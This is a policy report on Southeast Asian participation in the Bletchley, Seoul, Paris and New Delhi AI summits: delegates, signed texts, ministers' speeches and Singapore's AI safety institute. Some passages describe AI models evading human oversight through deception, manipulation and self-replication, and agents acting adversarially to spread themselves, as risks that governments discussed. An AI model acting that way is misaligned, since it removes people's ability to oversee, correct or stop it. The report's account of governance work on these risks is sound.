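# Southeast Asian governments at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

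## Who represented Southeast Asia and what each country signed

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Each ended with joint texts on the technology's risks and benefits. Five Southeast Asian countries signed at least one of these texts. Singapore and Indonesia signed at all three summits, the Philippines at Bletchley and Seoul, and Cambodia and Thailand only in Paris.

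The British government held the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier AI" was the summits' term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much broader. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) said that heads of state, companies, researchers, non-governmental organisations and artists would attend, and the participants discussed jobs and energy as well as safety.

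Southeast Asian delegates at the three summits represented their own governments, not the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental organisation, which decides by consensus and rarely binds its members. ASEAN had ten members at the time: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes seven multilateral bodies, among them the United Nations and the Council of Europe, but not ASEAN. In Seoul the European Union was the only regional body to join the governments' texts. In Paris both the European Union and the African Union Commission signed, but ASEAN again did not. An ASEAN official may still have attended in Seoul or Paris, since the lists of signatories don't show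 everyone who was there.

### The delegates

Singapore sent a minister to each summit, and its prime minister joined the first two by video. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Lee joined Bletchley remotely on the second day, while Josephine Teo, the communications and information minister, represented the country in person. According to the ministry's *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), Wong joined the virtual leaders' session, while Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, attended in Seoul. Teo attended the Paris summit.

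Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, went to Bletchley. For Seoul, the evidence shows only who planned to go. Rizal (2024) reported in the Indonesian magazine *InfoKomputer* that Patria had announced that he and his minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, would both travel, and that Setiadi would attend the ministers' meeting. ANTARA's *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris* (2025), published after the summit, names Meutya Hafid, by then the minister, as Indonesia's representative on behalf of President Prabowo Subianto, whom President Emmanuel Macron of France had invited. Hafid also spoke at a ministers' meeting in Paris on 9 February, the day before the summit opened, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia pushes for inclusive AI governance at global summit* (2025). Patria, still the deputy, described the summit to reporters in Jakarta a week after it took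 place.

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* quoted Philippine undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, who expected Ivan John Uy, the secretary of information and communications technology, to take part. *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), on Batapa-Sigue's website, confirms that the Philippines took part at Bletchley but does not say who went, so Uy's participation there is uncertain. It lists Uy among the ministers in Seoul. The Philippine Department of Science and Technology reported that its secretary, Renato Solidum, joined the main plenary session in Paris and spoke at a UNESCO side event.

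Thailand sent Wisit Wisitsora-at, the most senior civil servant in its digital ministry, and Saran Charoensuwan, its ambassador in Paris, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand engages in SAIA Summit to promote AI ethics and digital equity*. Cambodia's delegate is less clear. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025) lists a Cambodian minister among the speakers at the UNESCO event but gives no name. Bùi Hoàng Phương, a deputy minister of information and communications, led Vietnam's delegation, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam reaffirms commitment to AI development cooperation* (2025).

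| Summit | Country | Representative | Joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Singapore | Josephine Teo, minister; Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister, by video | Bletchley Declaration; leaders' statement on safety testing |
| Bletchley | Indonesia | Nezar Patria, deputy minister | Bletchley Declaration |
| Bletchley | Philippines | Ivan John Uy, secretary (announced beforehand; attendance unconfirmed) | Bletchley Declaration |
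| Seoul, May 2024 | Singapore | Janil Puthucheary, senior minister of state; Lawrence Wong, prime minister, by video | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Seoul | Indonesia | Budi Arie Setiadi, minister, and Nezar Patria, deputy minister (both planned; attendance unconfirmed) | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Seoul | Philippines | Ivan John Uy, secretary | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
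| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore | Josephine Teo, minister | Paris statement |
| Paris | Indonesia | Meutya Hafid, minister | Paris statement |
| Paris | Thailand | Wisit Wisitsora-at, permanent secretary; Saran Charoensuwan, ambassador | Paris statement |
| Paris | Cambodia | A minister (name not known) | Paris statement |
| Paris | Philippines | Renato Solidum, secretary | Not on the lists of signatories |
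| Paris | Vietnam | Bùi Hoàng Phương, deputy minister | Not on the lists of signatories |

### Leaders' texts and wider texts

At both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, a large group of countries agreed to one text and a much smaller group agreed to another. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the smaller group both times.

The wider text at Bletchley was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November 2023. The UK government's published text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is diplomatic wording for loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system.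 The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop policies in proportion to them, and support an international network of research on frontier safety. Each government kept a good deal of freedom, because the text allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The signatories also welcomed help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity.

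A smaller session the next day dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, as well as ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The countries were the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards common methods, and share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be used. Sharing results may well have been the most valuable of these plans for Singapore, since none of the ten companies was Southeast Asian. The document was a statement by the British chair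 recording what the participants had recognised, and nobody signed it as they might a treaty.

The same ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test AI models and research their risks. It calls for these institutes to cooperate, and an annexed statement of intent outlines an international network. Most of the rest covers compatible rules, development, human rights and work with other international bodies.

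Lee joined the Bletchley leaders at the invitation of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and Wong joined the Seoul leaders at the invitation of Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol. Two months before Bletchley, Singapore had also launched a strategic partnership with Britain that covered international standards for AI, among other things. There is no record of whether the hosts offered Indonesia or the Philippines a place, so their absence from these two texts does not show that they refused.

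### What the ministers agreed in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024 covers severe risks in more detail than any other text that Indonesia or the Philippines signed at these summits. Ministers from 27 countries, including Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines, agreed to it, as did a representative of the European Union. Most of what it says about dangerous capabilities and testing is in five paragraphs.

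Paragraph 1.2 has three parts, which do not affect every signatory equally. First, the ministers recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. This covers deployment and use as well as development, so it applies even to a country that only imports its models. Second, they recognised an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations, but only for models developed in their own jurisdictions, which leaves a government with no frontier developer at home little to do. Third, they acknowledged a role in identifying risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The suggested criteria include a model's capabilities and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and where and how widely people use it.

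Paragraph 1.3 covers one of two kinds of severe risk, chemical and biological weapons. A model poses this risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using these weapons or their means of delivery. The ministers tied this to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. They asked for more evidence on highly agentic models, which can act with little supervision, but did not make prevention conditional on it. In the same sentence, they acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models, where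 misalignment means behaviour at odds with what people intended. Three Southeast Asian governments signed this account of loss of control, which is much more concrete than the one at Bletchley.

In paragraph 1.6, the ministers planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to work together on testing guidelines, through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". The second phrase allowed for countries that had no such institute. The ministers also recognised a need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which has practical importance in a region with so many languages.

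W3, near the end of the statement, comes closest to setting a task with a deadline. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used much firmer wording, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore recognised roles, made plans and stated an ambition. No government committed to adopting a particular threshold or to stopping a model that crossed one.

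### How little of this survived in Paris

The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains almost none of it. In the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025), the six numbered paragraphs deal mainly with access to AI, digital divides, jobs, energy and the coordination of international governance. The signatories say they want AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they include safety in a list of questions for "global reflection".

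Only paragraph 5 is about trust and safety, and it is three sentences long. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement |
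|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk (1.2) | Nothing |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons (1.3) | Nothing |
| Evasion of human oversight (1.4) | Nothing |
| Cooperation through AI safety institutes (1.6) | General praise for the earlier summits' role in safety cooperation |
| Proposals on thresholds before Paris (W3) | No mention of any proposals |

The Paris statement was quite different from the one Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines had endorsed in Seoul. For Cambodia and Thailand, which had signed neither of the earlier widely signed texts, its only commitment to specific work on AI risk was the one on information integrity and transparency. Singapore and Indonesia did not withdraw from the Seoul statement by signing in Paris, but the Paris statement left out the task in W3, which had come due.

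### The Philippines, Cambodia and the Paris lists

The Philippines had a cabinet secretary in Paris but is missing from the published lists of signatories. The French presidency's press office issued the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February, and a copy of that text lists neither the Philippines nor Cambodia. The Canadian list includes Cambodia but not the Philippines.

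Cambodia seems to have been missing from the early list because it signed late or because of a clerical error. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. The early list was also compiled hastily. It has 58 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57 countries. The Canadian list includes Cambodia and lists Estonia once, which brings the total to 58. In United Nations in Cambodia's *Workshop on "Prepare Cambodia for Artificial Intelligence"*, the speaker gave the same total and confirmed that Cambodia had signed.

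No such confirmation has turned up for the Philippines. Neither the Philippine Department of Science and Technology nor the Department of Foreign Affairs mentioned the statement in its account of Solidum's visit, and neither gave a reason for not joining it. A later signature is possible in principle. New Zealand was listed as an attendee at Bletchley but joined the Bletchley Declaration only in October 2024, almost a year later.

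Attending without signing was not unusual. China attended the Seoul summit in person but is not among the signatories of the ministers' statement. In Paris, the United States and Britain both declined to sign (DW, 2025), and Vietnam is on neither list. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against "excessive regulation". Nothing suggests that the Philippines or Vietnam shared that objection.

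### New Delhi, and the weight of a signature

India held the next summit in the series in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists five ASEAN members among the endorsers: Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore. The Philippines returned, Myanmar was new, and Thailand, which had signed in Paris, did not endorse it. Three countries outside ASEAN, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, joined later, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration's short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry, but the declaration contains nothing on risk thresholds or on models that evade oversight. Both the United States and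 China endorsed it, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described it as nonbinding.

The same is true of the texts from the earlier summits. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) recorded the member states' clearance of the Paris statement as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. The French presidency's list of signatories to that statement also included private bodies, such as the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumers' organisation. A government's signature on any of these texts is good evidence that it was willing to be associated with the wording on that date. Other evidence is needed to show whether it then tested a model, wrote a rule or spent any money.

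The official lists are even weaker evidence of which individuals attended. Britain's list for Bletchley names governments and organisations but no individuals. It was also a list of expected guests, last updated the day before the summit, and it omits Chile, which the declaration counts among the countries represented. The names in the table above therefore come from ministries' notices and press reports, and the entries for Uy at Bletchley and the Indonesian delegation in Seoul are based on announcements made in advance.

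## What the ministers said about AI safety

Josephine Teo chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control. The summary of that discussion, one of eight roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is the most specific document linking a Southeast Asian minister to frontier risk.

The participants thought the models of 2023 were fairly easy to control. Those models needed a person to prompt them, usually failed to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the outside world. Future models would probably improve in all these ways. Even a system with high cognitive abilities might not make decisions as a person would, and without adequate supervision it might consider actions that its developers had not expected or intended.

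According to the text, AI models at the time posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But there was too little evidence to rule out that a future model could threaten humanity's existence if it was misaligned, misused or badly controlled.

The participants thought that greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable so that people could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while safety research continued. This would need new incentives and would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from evading the rules. The participants also thought society could take milder steps immediately, such as not letting AI systems make some decisions, testing models in secure environments and studying how loss of control might happen. None of the other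 seven summaries mentions a pause.

The chair's summary was not a statement of Singapore's policy. It condenses what the participants said and does not attribute any point to a speaker. One participant may have proposed a pause while others only declined to rule it out. The British government discussed the points with each chair, so Teo presumably had a chance to object to the wording. But Britain published them as host of the summit and added that they were not British policy either. Half of the eight chairs came from research bodies and non-profit organisations and could not have committed a government to anything.

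### Singapore's own statements

Three weeks later, Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, asked Teo what the government planned to do after signing the Bletchley Declaration. Her written answer appears in *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (Leader of the Opposition, Singapore, 2023). Teo said that international alignment on governance gave businesses and citizens more certainty, and that Singapore would build on its partnerships with Britain's AI safety institute and with the United States. Officials had just mapped AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, against an American framework for managing AI risk. She did not propose restricting or pausing frontier AI development.

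Lee Hsien Loong was blunter. Before the summit, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had announced only that he would speak about a practical, risk-based approach and the need to involve many kinds of participants. In a social media post after the summit, reprinted by IN Diplomacy, he wrote that countries developing frontier AI would compete but had to work together for their mutual security, because "No one benefits when AI systems go rogue." They would eventually need some global understanding, he wrote, to prevent AI from creating "strategic risks and instability". Singapore's Economic Development Board quoted other parts of the same post, so there is little doubt that it is genuine. "Go rogue" is vague and could mean anything from a malfunction to a system that resists its operators.

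Six days after the summit, Lee showed that he took the second possibility seriously. At a gala dinner, John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, asked him whether AI was a bigger change than the internet. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum 2023*, Lee (2023) replied that he did not pretend to understand how the technology worked, and that even the researchers probably didn't know where it was going. He believed people could in principle build a machine that thinks and acts like a human being. But if it were as smart as its makers, they could not "pre-program it to be stupid enough to be killed". They might fit a special button and expect the machine to obey, but they would not have thought of all the consequences. Lee added that some of the people making the breakthroughs were worried, and that governments had reason to pay attention. He announced no policy, but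 because he was answering a journalist's questions, the words are more likely to be his own than the words of a prepared speech would be.

Teo sounded quite different on 16 November, in an interview for a European conference on AI. She attributed public unease to scams, cyberattacks and disinformation (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's virtual interview*, 2023). She argued that AI needed the public's trust, which depended on guardrails and help for workers. She said government and industry also had to trust each other enough to test systems together, as did governments to bring their rules closer. She recalled Bletchley as a discussion of AI safety, "especially with foundation models", and mentioned a new testing partnership with Britain. She did not bring up the session on loss of control, which she had chaired fifteen days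 earlier.

Much less is known about what Singapore's ministers said in Seoul. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs notice includes no remarks by Lawrence Wong or Janil Puthucheary. The defence minister later recalled, in one sentence of *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024), that Wong had highlighted the country's National AI Strategy 2.0, which aims to harness AI's benefits while limiting its harm. For Puthucheary, the nearest substitute is a speech he gave at a cybersecurity conference that October, *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel* (Puthucheary, 2024). He warned of attackers who insert backdoors into open-source components or extract data from models. He also spoke of "systemic risks", by which he meant that many companies could lose access to their AI services at once. He said people had to be able to trust AI before they would adopt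 it. He did not discuss models that escape oversight, although a cybersecurity conference may not have been the obvious place to do so.

Nine days after the Seoul summit closed, Teo (2024), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, explained why Singapore had no overarching AI law and "no immediate plans" for one. Existing laws covered some harms. The government could order corrections to fake news however it was produced, and guidelines on fair employment applied to biased hiring with or without AI. Parliament could update other laws, as it had done to cover sexual blackmail with deepfake images. Preventing harm through better design was much harder. Teo compared AI with early cars, which people bought before anyone understood all the risks or knew which measures would reduce them. Governments first had to develop and validate such measures for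 AI, and would then have a stronger basis for new laws. The Bletchley participants had considered almost the reverse order, in which restrictions would come first to allow time for the research.

In Paris, Teo presented safety mainly as a way to support adoption. At a side event, she argued that people might support AI more strongly if they could trust it, Roy Choudhury reported in *Singapore reiterates commitment to use AI to improve lives*. Singapore therefore wanted robust frameworks and the ability to test systems. The next day, on a panel on trustworthy innovation between industry and government, she acknowledged that officials understood some things about AI well and others poorly, according to *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

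In April 2025, Teo came closer to the Bletchley discussion when she addressed AI researchers in Singapore. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said that systems could now "plan, delegate and execute complex tasks". Participants in the 2023 roundtable had listed weak planning among the reasons models were easy to control. Teo also mentioned "unsettling questions on AI alignment" alongside jobs, deepfakes and scams, and recalled talking with some of those present about frontier models that were becoming less predictable and harder to evaluate.

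At the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, Teo explained why she might choose other subjects for other audiences (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo 2026). Within ASEAN she would advocate an approach that dealt with "near and present dangers", because if the conversation felt too theoretical, "we risk losing my colleagues' attention". Almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and she thought cybersecurity would soon be just as prominent. She also warned that risks could "easily go out of control" when attackers targeted systems made up of several AI agents. She was talking about cyberattacks rather than models that evade their overseers, though the phrase resembles the language of Bletchley. She did add that her government wanted to think carefully about how much agency to give such systems.

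Teo was open to binding rules by this time. She argued that IKEA shoppers can trust that the company has tested its sofas, by having them jumped on perhaps 25,000 times, and that it was unreasonable to expect AI users to set safety conditions for themselves. She said policymakers had to work out where to make requirements mandatory and where insurance or industry schemes might work better. Badly targeted rules, she warned, would slow innovation and give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

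Teo spoke on a second panel the same day with Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Cormann said that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and monitor systems, and Tallinn wanted the leading companies to slow down. Teo used an example from aviation. She said that air traffic controllers need research, tests and simulations to know how far behind an A380 the next aircraft may safely take off, and that an airline will struggle if every country sets a different distance. When the moderator asked for priorities for the next year or two, Teo chose updated research priorities and better testing tools. Her answer was brief, but she did not use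 the opportunity to support a pause.

Three months later, Teo used the term "loss of control" herself. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), she told AI safety researchers on 18 May that cyberattacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". She said experts were raising other security concerns, including loss of control, and that studies already suggested some AI agents would act adversarially to spread themselves at the expense of safety. She asked researchers to make AI more controllable as well as more capable. These remarks take up a few sentences in a long speech that also covers scams, jobs and dependence on foreign companies. She presented safety as part of what Singapore could offer investors and researchers, not as "a brake on innovation".

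Other speeches from the same months dealt less with frontier AI. On 13 May, Wong called for a balance between safety and innovation, and spoke about scams, deepfakes, wrong medical diagnoses and fatal accidents with self-driving cars, according to VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*. In July, Teo told the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva, that people would not use a technology they did not trust, and acknowledged that much about AI's risks remained unknown, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The rest of her reported advice was about infrastructure, data, skills, guidelines and technical standards.

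Singapore's leaders have continued to mention loss of control, but it has been a minor theme since 2023. Teo has discussed it most clearly when speaking to researchers. With businesses and other governments, she has talked much more about testing, trust and adoption. The idea of restricting frontier development has not reappeared in any of her known speeches.

### Indonesia's case for a wider summit

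Nezar Patria told the Bletchley summit that humans were responsible for making AI improve people's welfare. He made three ethical points, according to ANTARA (2023). First, those who develop and use AI should plan for the short, medium and long term, and understand AI's effects throughout its life cycle. Second, the world needed an inclusive platform for regular discussion of how AI was developing and how people were using it. Third, users should have good intentions and avoid activities that could threaten mankind.

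The report mentions "threats to humanity", which sounds like it refers to existential risk. Patria's examples were much more ordinary: faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing, copyright disputes, job losses and data privacy. His third point also attributes the danger to the user's intentions. The report does not mention the possibility that a system might act against the wishes of a well-meaning user, which Teo's roundtable was discussing at the same summit.

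Patria was more specific about the summit itself. According to ANTARA, he made three recommendations:

- Governments should take affirmative action to help developing countries build AI. This meant more inclusive cooperation, partnerships between global companies and local firms, a narrower digital divide and the transfer of technology.
- More countries should take part in the summit, so that it could discuss safety and security more comprehensively.
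- Governments should respect differences in countries' roles, capacities and outlooks, and let each country develop and manage AI according to its own capacity.

Patria also asked for "a more inclusive and open discussion on the formulation of communiques", with all countries invited. Indonesia had just joined the Bletchley Declaration, so he was criticising the procedure while his government accepted the result. He thought more countries would come if the summit became a global platform like the meetings of the United Nations or the G20. Fewer countries belong to the G20 than had agreed to the declaration, so he may have been thinking of its standing as much as its size.

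The Geneva dialogue of 2026 was closer to what he wanted. It involved all 193 member states of the United Nations, according to GovInsider, which contrasted it with the smaller group behind Bletchley. Many other governments wanted the same thing, and nothing suggests that Indonesia's request caused the change.

In Paris, Meutya Hafid largely repeated Patria's case for developing countries. Azhar, in *Indonesia calls for inclusive and equitable AI governance*, quoted her as saying that Indonesia had come to ensure AI policies "reflect the interests of developing countries". She offered to act as a bridge between them and the developed world. She named risks to privacy and data security, problems in moving data across borders, and the misuse of technology. At another forum around the same time, she said that AI was an opportunity and not a threat, and cited a forecast that it would replace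 85 million jobs but create 97 million.

Patria's account of Paris was about how prepared countries are for AI. According to ANTARA, he said several governments, including some in ASEAN, had asked about Indonesia's experience with UNESCO's assessment of this readiness. Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment. UNESCO had advised it to create a national AI agency, widen access to education and infrastructure, and involve researchers and start-ups from outside Java.

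By the New Delhi summit, Patria was most concerned that AI had not yet brought enough benefit. According to VOI's *Komdigi Promotes the Use of AI that is Oriented towards Public Interest*, he rated its global impact at only "six out of ten". He also said that developing countries needed "meaningful access" to technology that met real needs in health, education and local economies. The article does not include the harms he had listed at Bletchley, but development had already been his first recommendation in 2023, so the change was mainly in emphasis.

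### The Philippines, from misuse to skills

The Philippine government knew that Bletchley would deal with loss of control. British diplomats and Philippine officials discussed the summit at a roundtable in Manila two weeks beforehand, and the UK government described the summit as addressing both misuse and loss of control. But the objectives for the Philippines' participation were training, data literacy, transparency, contact with stakeholders and knowledge exchange. Undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue added common standards and metrics, and spoke of guarding against misuse.

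Two weeks after Bletchley, Ivan John Uy said in San Francisco that the Philippines needed a workforce that was both "AI-enabled" and "cybersecurity aware", RTVM (2023) reported. The following March, he told a conference on democracy in Seoul that governments had to align AI "with human values, ethics, and principles". Researchers use similar words for the problem of controlling advanced systems, but Uy was speaking about democracy. The Philippine Embassy in Seoul's *Philippines Advocates for Safe and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) linked his remarks to the misuse of AI, the skills of Filipino workers and disruption to the 2025 elections.

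At the AI summit in Seoul that May, Uy said it was crucial to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity". These were the summit's three official themes, so his statement is weak evidence of his own priorities. The post by Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2024) that quoted him is more informative because its summary of the ministers' statement includes the warning about models that evade human oversight.

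Uy later warned against regulating AI "so much that it destroys our opportunities", but accepted that the government had to ensure safety and ethical use. The Inquirer's *DICT chief* reported his remarks as lawmakers considered an AI bill before the 2025 elections. Uy was also worried about disinformation.

In Paris, Renato Solidum spoke mostly about capacity. The Philippine Department of Science and Technology reported that its programmes had trained more than 49,000 people in data science and AI, and that the country had invested in over 100 AI research projects between 2018 and 2024. It had also just launched a plan for a national AI research hub. Solidum called for ethical governance and investment in AI-driven industries. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs said that the government was developing AI as a service for public agencies, local industries and researchers.

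Solidum talked less about risk than Uy had, and more about skills, research and investment. The shift was smaller than it looks, because training had been an objective since before Bletchley. The two secretaries also had different responsibilities, Uy for communications technology and Solidum for science. Solidum was addressing a UNESCO session on how countries were preparing for AI, and he might well have talked about risk if asked.

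### Does only Singapore worry about the frontier?

These statements are commonly read as showing that Singapore speaks about frontier risk, while its neighbours speak about access and present harms. The evidence for the first half is good. No known speech by an Indonesian or Philippine delegate resembles Lee's answer about a machine that its makers cannot switch off, or Teo's remarks about agents that spread themselves. Patria, Hafid, Uy and Solidum talked about what people might do with AI, or what their countries needed in order to use it.

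The comparison is uneven, however, because Singapore's government publishes full transcripts in English, some thousands of words long, while Patria's Bletchley remarks are available only in two short, translated news reports based on his ministry's statements, and Uy's contribution in Seoul is recorded in one sentence. An agency reporter has to choose a few points for readers at home and could easily drop a technical passage about control. A 300-word summary of Teo's May 2026 speech might also have left out loss of control. Prepared speeches, which officials often draft, show what a government wanted an audience to hear, but not what the minister argued in a closed session or how much the subject mattered when the government set its budget.

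Singapore's speeches also make many of the points usually attributed to its neighbours. Teo spends far more time on scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks than on loss of control. Lee wrote after Bletchley that the conversation on safety "cannot just be amongst the few", and Teo said two weeks later that a few countries could not speak for everyone. Their argument is close to Patria's, although Singapore took part in the leaders' session and Indonesia did not.

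Singapore's neighbours have also sometimes addressed future risks. Indonesia and the Philippines agreed to the Seoul passage on models that evade human oversight. On the second New Delhi panel, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, began with online fraud, scams and deepfakes, much as Teo had predicted her ASEAN colleagues would. But he also said, according to Digital Watch, that governments needed institutions with the expertise to prepare for the risks of the next generation of technology.

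## Singapore's safety institute and the technical work after the summits

Singapore was working with Britain on AI testing before it had a safety institute. Britain launched its own institute at the Bletchley summit and announced a testing partnership with Singapore there. On 6 November 2024, Josephine Teo and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation under which the two countries' institutes would do joint research and work towards shared standards and guidance. The institutes' staff were already testing a model together by then.

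### An institute inside a university centre

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University also serves as Singapore's AI safety institute. In June 2022 Teo announced the centre, which would work on privacy protection, data sharing and digital identity. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), two public bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), planned to invest S$50 million in it. IMDA, which regulates and promotes the digital sector, made the centre the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Ministers agreed their statement in Seoul the same day.

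The S$50 million grant is a poor guide to what Singapore spends on AI safety. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, it began in October 2022, well before the centre took on its second role, and also supports privacy research, products for the market and the training of 100 specialists.

IMDA develops the policy and represents the institute abroad, and the centre does the technical work with IMDA's help. The institute tests how models behave in different languages and cultures, and how AI agents behave when they carry out tasks on their own. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependency on AI. Its remit does not include stopping a company from releasing a model.

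### From a statement of intent to a network

The Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the leaders' declaration, did not specify how the network would be organised. The signatories wanted their institutes to use compatible methods and to share information about models, tests and incidents where possible. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

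The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member. Germany and Italy are not listed, although they had accepted the statement of intent. Kenya was not among the leaders who agreed the statement but is now a member.

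After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The network now describes its purpose as strengthening the science of evaluation.

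Singapore does a large share of the network's practical work. It has led or helped lead all three of the network's published joint tests, and much of the testing ran on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source toolkit. In 2026 its institute wrote the network's discussion paper on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The network's first best-practice guide, published that July, also refers evaluators to Moonshot and to IMDA's advice on testing applications.

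### The first two joint tests

In joint testing, several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found three published exercises and none since.

| | First, November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain (cybersecurity) |
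| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two agents for fraud and leaks; two open models for cybersecurity |
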